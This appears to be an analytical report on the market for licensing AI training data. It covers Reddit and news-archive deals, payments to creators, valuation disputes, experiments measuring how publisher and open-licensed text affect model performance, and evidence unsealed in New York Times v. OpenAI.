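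Reddit would make up a larger share of a smaller corpus, about 5% of the 12.5 trillion tokens that *Motif 3* (2026) reports for its model and about 8% of the 8.2 trillion in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). These percentages compare size only, since none of the three developers is among the leading buyers on Kelly's list.

Suppose, generously, that a developer licensed Reddit and twenty news archives of 50 billion tokens each. It would have 1.68 trillion tokens, or about 5% of a corpus as large as DeepSeek's. The developer could raise that share by training on the licensed text several times, or lower it by discarding repetitive posts. It would already have scraped some of this material, so the licenses would add less than 5% in new text.

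Licensed and scraped text also compete with material that developers make themselves. In the open training data listed in *K2-Horizon* (2026), web and question-answering text takes up 5.3 of about 21.6 terabytes. Most of the rest is math, code and reasoning data, including rewritten text.

Developers could meet current disclosure standards without revealing how many tokens they have licensed. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), for example, scores developers on what they publish about their models, with criteria for the size of the data, its main domains and where others could obtain it.

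### Paying people to make new data

Some AI developers pay to have experts write specialized training data. Mercor, a company that connects developers with these experts, has annual recurring revenue (a yearly rate based on current business) of $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

Five of the largest reported payments for existing text total only about $200 million a year. They are Google's to Reddit, OpenAI's and Meta's to News Corp, Amazon's to The New York Times, and OpenAI's to the magazine publisher People Inc., which Price puts at $16 million or more. Comparing this total with Mercor's revenue leaves out private licenses and Mercor's competitors. Mercor also has to pay its experts out of its revenue, while a publisher licensing an old archive has almost no extra costs.

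Developers appear willing to spend heavily on data they can't get for free. Crawlers can't collect a specialist's commissioned answers from the web, and the buyer can request answers on exactly the subjects its model handles badly.

### Who receives the money

Commissioned experts are paid directly, but most creators of licensed work are not. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 compensate the original creators. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with authors, and Le Monde's journalists receive 25% of its licensing revenue, a share they won through their union.

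Jia and colleagues found revenue sharing in only 6 of their 73 deals. They conclude that documented royalties to creators round to zero, but only one of the six deals has a public figure, $2,500, so the actual payments could be much larger. Both papers also treat News Corp's journalists as uncompensated, although News Corp pays them salaries. The complaint is stronger for Reddit's users, who received nothing for their posts.

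Many publishers receive nothing from licensing. Price notes that local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in languages other than English are largely absent from the market, because most deals go to established brands with lawyers who can negotiate them. Publishers with direct agreements are getting less of the traffic they hoped for. Their click-through rates fell from 8.8% to 1.3% during 2025, according to TollBit, a company that tracks AI crawlers.

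### The dispute over what one work is worth

The law professor Matthew Sag argues that licensing can't work at the scale of the internet, because the marginal value of a single work is close to zero. By the Reddit estimate, Google's reported fee comes to about a third of a cent per post or comment each year. At the same rate, a 750-word web article would earn nine cents. Finding its owner, checking the rights and sending the money would cost far more than that.

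Reddit avoids those costs because one contract covers billions of items. This helps explain why the money goes to companies that hold many people's work and why individual writers receive so little of it.

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) value training text at what it would cost to pay people to write it again. They assume that a person types 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That works out to about $1,600 per million tokens. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimate that this labor would usually cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

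The assumptions are deliberately low. Under them, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000, but its 15th edition cost $32 million. Even so, Kandpal and Raffel calculate that the data would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of ten developers, and more than a full year's revenue at three.

The weakness of this approach is that a buyer would not pay the replacement cost. The text already exists, and copying it costs almost nothing. A developer that had to commission all its text would order far less and choose it more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel estimate what developers owe writers, which is as much a moral question as an economic one.

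Sag's point and theirs can both be true. Removing one article from the training data would hardly change a model, but removing all the text would leave no model. The price of a corpus therefore depends on how many owners bargain together and whether they can withhold their work. For 33 trillion tokens, Reddit's $88 rate would cost $2.9 billion a year, while Kandpal and Raffel's labor rate would cost $53 billion, paid once.

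Sellers reply that near-zero value applies to ordinary old web text, not to scarce or fresh content. Bill Gross, whose company ProRata.ai builds systems to pay publishers, told Digiday that developers already have a trillion words and don't badly need more for training, but do want current material for answers. Google's position is partly similar. It holds that training on the public web is fair use but points to paid deals for specialized content, according to *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* (Southern, 2026).

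The Open Markets Institute argues in its report that charging only for live access, with a fee for each fetched article, misses much of the value of publishers' work, which also contributes to training, factual accuracy and the credibility of AI answers. This gives sellers a reason to ask for more, but it doesn't show how much more a developer that already has the old articles would pay.

Pooling addresses the bargaining problem more directly, because a developer can do without one newspaper more easily than it can do without hundreds. Buttle, a project lead for a publishers' coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights, told the Reuters Institute that news should follow the music industry in making unpaid use harder. But members of a pool have to divide what they win. If a collective won $1 billion a year for all the owners of a 33-trillion-token corpus and divided it by length,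 a 750-word article would earn three cents a year, and a publisher with five million such articles would receive about $150,000 a year.

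## Whether such content improves models: experiments and internal documents

### What an ideal test would compare

Licensing fees usually cover several things, so an archive's effect on a model can't be inferred from them. To measure it, a developer would have to train three models of the size it sells, with the same design, computing power and other data. One would be trained without the archive, one with whatever crawlers can collect of it, and one with the licensed version. Comparing the third model with the first would show the value of the content, and comparing it with the second would show the value of the license for training. The developer would also have to repeat each run, because two models trained on the same data differ a little by chance.

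A large developer could run this test, but it has little reason to publish a result that would help sellers set their prices. Academic and nonprofit researchers have tested parts of the question on much smaller models.

### General ability without the sites that refuse

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured what a developer loses by excluding websites that refuse AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that were refusing AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the collection by 8%, with news, science and health sites among the largest losses. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the reduced one.

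Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the full-data model averaged 42.5 and the reduced-data model 42.8. Another model, whose training data also left out pages from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6.

These scores are less conclusive than they look. The reduced-data model leads only because of its WinoGrande score, and without that test the full-data model is ahead by 0.3 points. The full-data model scored 52.2% on WinoGrande, where guessing scores about 50%, so removing data could not have lowered the score much further. A larger model might have shown a loss.

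Kandpal, Lester and colleagues went further in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) and used only text in the public domain or under open licenses. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. On more than half of the tests, it beat models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. It was especially good at code and academic knowledge but did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the open collection. Reddit has plenty of text on such subjects and might fill the gap, but the experiment did not test that.

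The open model's rivals dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat it on most tests after training on 36 trillion tokens. We can't tell from that comparison how much of the difference came from the kind of text and how much from the amount. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train a second model on just 2 trillion tokens. Open text was enough to train a small model that was competitive by 2023 standards, but there is far too little of it to fill a corpus like DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens without heavy repetition.

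### Specialist knowledge and obscure books

Adding medical text helped more than adding news. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded sites that refuse crawlers, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with or without the medical sites among them. Adding the medical sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0. Adding news sites instead did not help with questions based on Reuters articles, where the score went from 65.1 to 64.6. But the medical sites held about ten times as much text as the news sites, so quantity may explain part of the difference.

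The researchers also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, with help from the AI model DeepSeek-R1. In the runs on 100 billion tokens, the full-data model answered 28.9% correctly and the reduced-data model 27.5%. Fan and colleagues interpret this gap as lost knowledge, but it is only 14 questions, and both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger, answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles. It may have learned the facts in training, or the questions may have contained clues to the answers.

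Removing a publisher's website doesn't remove all of the publisher's text. The share of documents containing a 50-word match with the Times's site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, partly because other sites republish its articles. A developer that respects the newspaper's refusal may still train on some of its journalism.

In *Cloze Encounters* (2025), Jia and Nagaraj compared books inside and outside Books3, a collection of pirated books that AI developers have used for training. They asked commercial models to fill in a missing name in a passage from each book. The models did better on books in the collection, and the advantage was greater for less popular books, likely because models can also learn about famous books from quotations and summaries across the web. But supplying a missing name is a narrow skill, and a model that has memorized more of an obscure novel may be no more useful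 to most users.

### Adding news and Reddit text

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI that can add or remove one kind of text at a time. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text with news and creative writing removed. They then trained separate modules on news, creative writing, math, code, academic papers, educational text and Reddit, and combined them with the original model.

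The average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4. Math and code tests account for about half of that gain, and the math score alone rose from 8.2 to 48.5. Some of the improvement may come from size, since the combined system uses 20 billion parameters at a time instead of 7 billion.

News text mainly helped the system write news. Its score on that task rose from 76.0 to 80.7. When the team removed the news module, news writing got worse, while other results hardly changed. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that removing news publishers had a small effect. However, few of the tests concerned recent or local events, where news text should help most.

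The Reddit result is harder to interpret. A model given further training on Reddit text alone averaged 30.7, well below the original model. This drop doesn't show that Reddit text is harmful, because a model that trains for long on one kind of text gets worse at other things. The training text was also very different from ordinary Reddit posts, since Shi and colleagues selected 151 communities with academic content and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite the posts as quiz questions.

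In a separate trial, a model trained on the rewritten posts scored 66% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 62% for one trained on the original posts. The team had chosen the communities using searches based on MMLU questions, which probably made the posts unusually useful for that test. Even so, rewriting the posts raised the score by four percentage points, and a developer can rewrite any copy it holds.

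The researchers had no license from Reddit or news publishers. They took news text from an existing web crawl and Reddit text from a copy made in March 2023, before Reddit restricted access.

### Where text is scarce

Publishers' text helped much more in Norwegian, which has far less text online than English. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues worked with the National Library of Norway, which had digitized almost all Norwegian books and about 85% of the country's newspapers. Media companies supplied more material, including paywalled articles. Crawlers could not reach much of this text, so it represents a licensed archive better than news from a web crawl does.

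The team trained models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 28 tasks. A model that trained on publishers' books and newspapers along with other text scored 6.73% higher on average than a base model without them. The team also gave the base model extra training on particular kinds of publishers' text:

| Text added | Words available | Average change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
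| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

The models in the table had about 16% more training than the base model, which may explain part of their gains. They all had the same amount of extra training, so comparisons among them are more reliable. Newspapers helped about twice as much as nonfiction books, despite containing fewer words. Fiction lowered the average score but made the model's writing more varied. De la Rosa and colleagues point out that judging fiction fairly would require new tests, such as tests of creative writing and plot understanding.

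The benefit of publishers' text almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The team suggests either that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more of any kind added little, or that its developer had already used similar material. Either would weaken a publisher's bargaining position with a developer that has a strong model.

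After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to how the project had interpreted their earlier agreements. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the base data and trained new models for release. The new models performed about as well as the old ones.

The Norwegian and English results are compatible if additional text helps less the more a developer already has. The Norwegian base data held about 40 billion words, including text in other languages, and the publishers' books and newspapers added 26 billion. An English-language developer can draw on trillions of words. By this reasoning, publishers in smaller languages have some of the most useful text to sell, yet they are largely absent from the licensing market.

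It is unclear whether these findings apply to the far larger models that developers sell. Fan and colleagues note that larger models memorize more and faster, so they might learn more from a single archive. But large models also train on more text, which gives them more chances to learn the same facts elsewhere.

### What the unsealed documents add

OpenAI and Microsoft can see how their own large models perform, so their internal messages could contain evidence that small experiments miss. Some of these messages became public on September 17, 2026, when the court in *New York Times v. OpenAI* unsealed a filing by the newspaper. According to Davies and Guaglione's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company's models were "particularly good at predicting text of news articles" and "very good at any news task." The court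 has yet to rule on fair use.

Brockman was describing what the models could do, not how much news text had contributed to those abilities. News is plentiful and follows familiar patterns, so a model could become good at predicting it without any one newspaper's archive. The remarks would be stronger evidence if he had compared models trained with and without news.

A Microsoft executive wrote that the companies had started a "doom loop" that would hurt both the web and the performance of their own models. This implies that the models depend on people continuing to publish, but the prediction is about the whole web and doesn't measure the value of any one publisher's work. Other messages concern competition. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, called its products "largely substitutive" and said publishers faced an "existential threat." That supports the publishers' claim of market harm,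 but a chatbot with live access to a newspaper's articles could take its readers even if training on its archive had added little.

The plaintiffs chose these quotations to help their case, and other messages may point the other way. Outsiders can't read much of the evidence. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* notes that the briefs all sides filed on September 4 are heavily redacted.

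The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants gave the newspaper's content "particular emphasis" when building their models. OpenAI says that it trained on a broad, undifferentiated sweep of internet text, according to PPC Land. If OpenAI did give the articles extra weight, it presumably expected them to be better training data than ordinary web pages, though it might have been wrong.

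In its October 23 response to the publishers' motion, OpenAI argued that training on the articles was transformative and that its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That count is relevant to whether ChatGPT reproduces articles but has little bearing on their training value, because a model can learn facts and style from an article without repeating it.

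### The value of content and the value of a license

Even if a kind of text greatly improves models, a license to it may not be worth buying. The open collection that Kandpal and colleagues built includes posts from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, taken from free copies at the Internet Archive. Those answers may be excellent training data, but developers can use the archived ones without paying Stack Overflow if they follow the open license's terms.

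Norway's paywalled articles differ from public web pages because crawlers can't collect a good copy of them, so a high price for such an archive is weak evidence of what permission to use public pages is worth. Sag makes a similar legal argument in a brief to the court in the OpenAI litigation (2026), saying that licenses bought for access or to avoid litigation "do not establish a broader market."

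If the courts rule that training on unlicensed copies is unlawful, a license will be worth up to the full value of the content to the developer. If most owners then withheld their work together, the developer's loss would be closer to that in the Common Pile experiment, which tested training on open text alone.
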